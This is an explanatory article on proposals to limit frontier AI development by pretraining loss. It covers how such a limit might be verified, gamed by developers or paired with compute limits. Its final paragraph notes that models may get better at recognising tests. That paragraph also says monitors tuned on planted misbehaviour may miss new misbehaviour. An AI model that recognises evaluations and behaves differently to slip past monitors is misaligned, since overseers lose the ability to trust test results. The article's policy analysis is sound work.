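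Loss is useful to a developer worried about delay, who can measure it as soon as pretraining ends without building any tasks. A strong model also doesn't run out of text to predict. But nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. OpenAI expects that as models approach that minimum, ever smaller improvements in loss will bring larger jumps in ability, so small measurement errors would matter more.

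Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December by publishing the loss curve for the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan thinks loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that a complete system of limits would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

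A loss limit would probably have treated GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 alike. The two models, released almost three years apart, had similar pretraining loss, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Yet Lee's figures imply that time horizons grew from 4 minutes to about 6 hours between them, a factor of 90. Some of the improvement in loss may be hidden because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per character would be a fairer comparison.

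A company could also game the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a very capable model that never produced the letter "Z" would have infinite perplexity. An auditor would easily notice this, but there are probably subtler tricks. They suggest that auditors read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It may sometimes be unclear whether a company is cheating, for example if it starts training models to predict several tokens at once.

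Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the limit or the industry relaxed it, progress could catch up very quickly. They would still welcome a loss limit, because it would provide extra time and a standard for the industry to improve on.

### What a loss limit would have to pass

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that OpenAI set no first limit or date, so nobody can verify a loss limit yet. Once a limit is set, the industry could check it in much the same way as any other score threshold.

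Every company would need to measure loss on the same held-out text. Microsoft's AI chief says the labs' current scores are not directly comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset, though it would also have to keep the text out of everyone's training data. If the text leaked, loss would fall and the limit could raise false alarms. Companies gaming the test would raise their measured loss, and the limit would then miss models it should catch.

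The evaluators would also need reference judgements of what each model could do after all its later training, made without knowledge of its loss. If they judged the models before that training, they would verify only that loss predicts the strength of an unfinished model. They could choose the loss limit using one company's models and check it on another's. They should include models with similar loss but different amounts of reinforcement learning, because the limit is most likely to fail on those.

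OpenAI's curve can't serve as the verification set. It covers only one company's models, and Pachocki matched capabilities to losses after seeing both. He says it wasn't clear beforehand that those capabilities would appear at those losses. His forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is a better test because he made it in advance, but almost any impressive new ability would fulfil it. To make it a proper test, OpenAI would have to name the capabilities it expects and say how it will recognise them.

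A limit on training compute would be a natural baseline for judging a limit based on loss. The loss limit should work better when companies find more efficient algorithms. If it doesn't, the compute limit is preferable because it is simpler. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with "other measurements", so evaluators would have to fix the combination before testing it.

Developers also need to verify the milestone for lifting a limit. Suppose the milestone is a monitoring system that catches 95% of planted misbehaviour. If the developer tuned the system on those examples, it might catch far fewer new ones, and the developer would then cross the limit without the protection meant to justify crossing it. The check would have to use models near the limit, because OpenAI expects models to get better at recognising tests as loss falls, and a monitor that works on today's models may fail on models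 near the limit.
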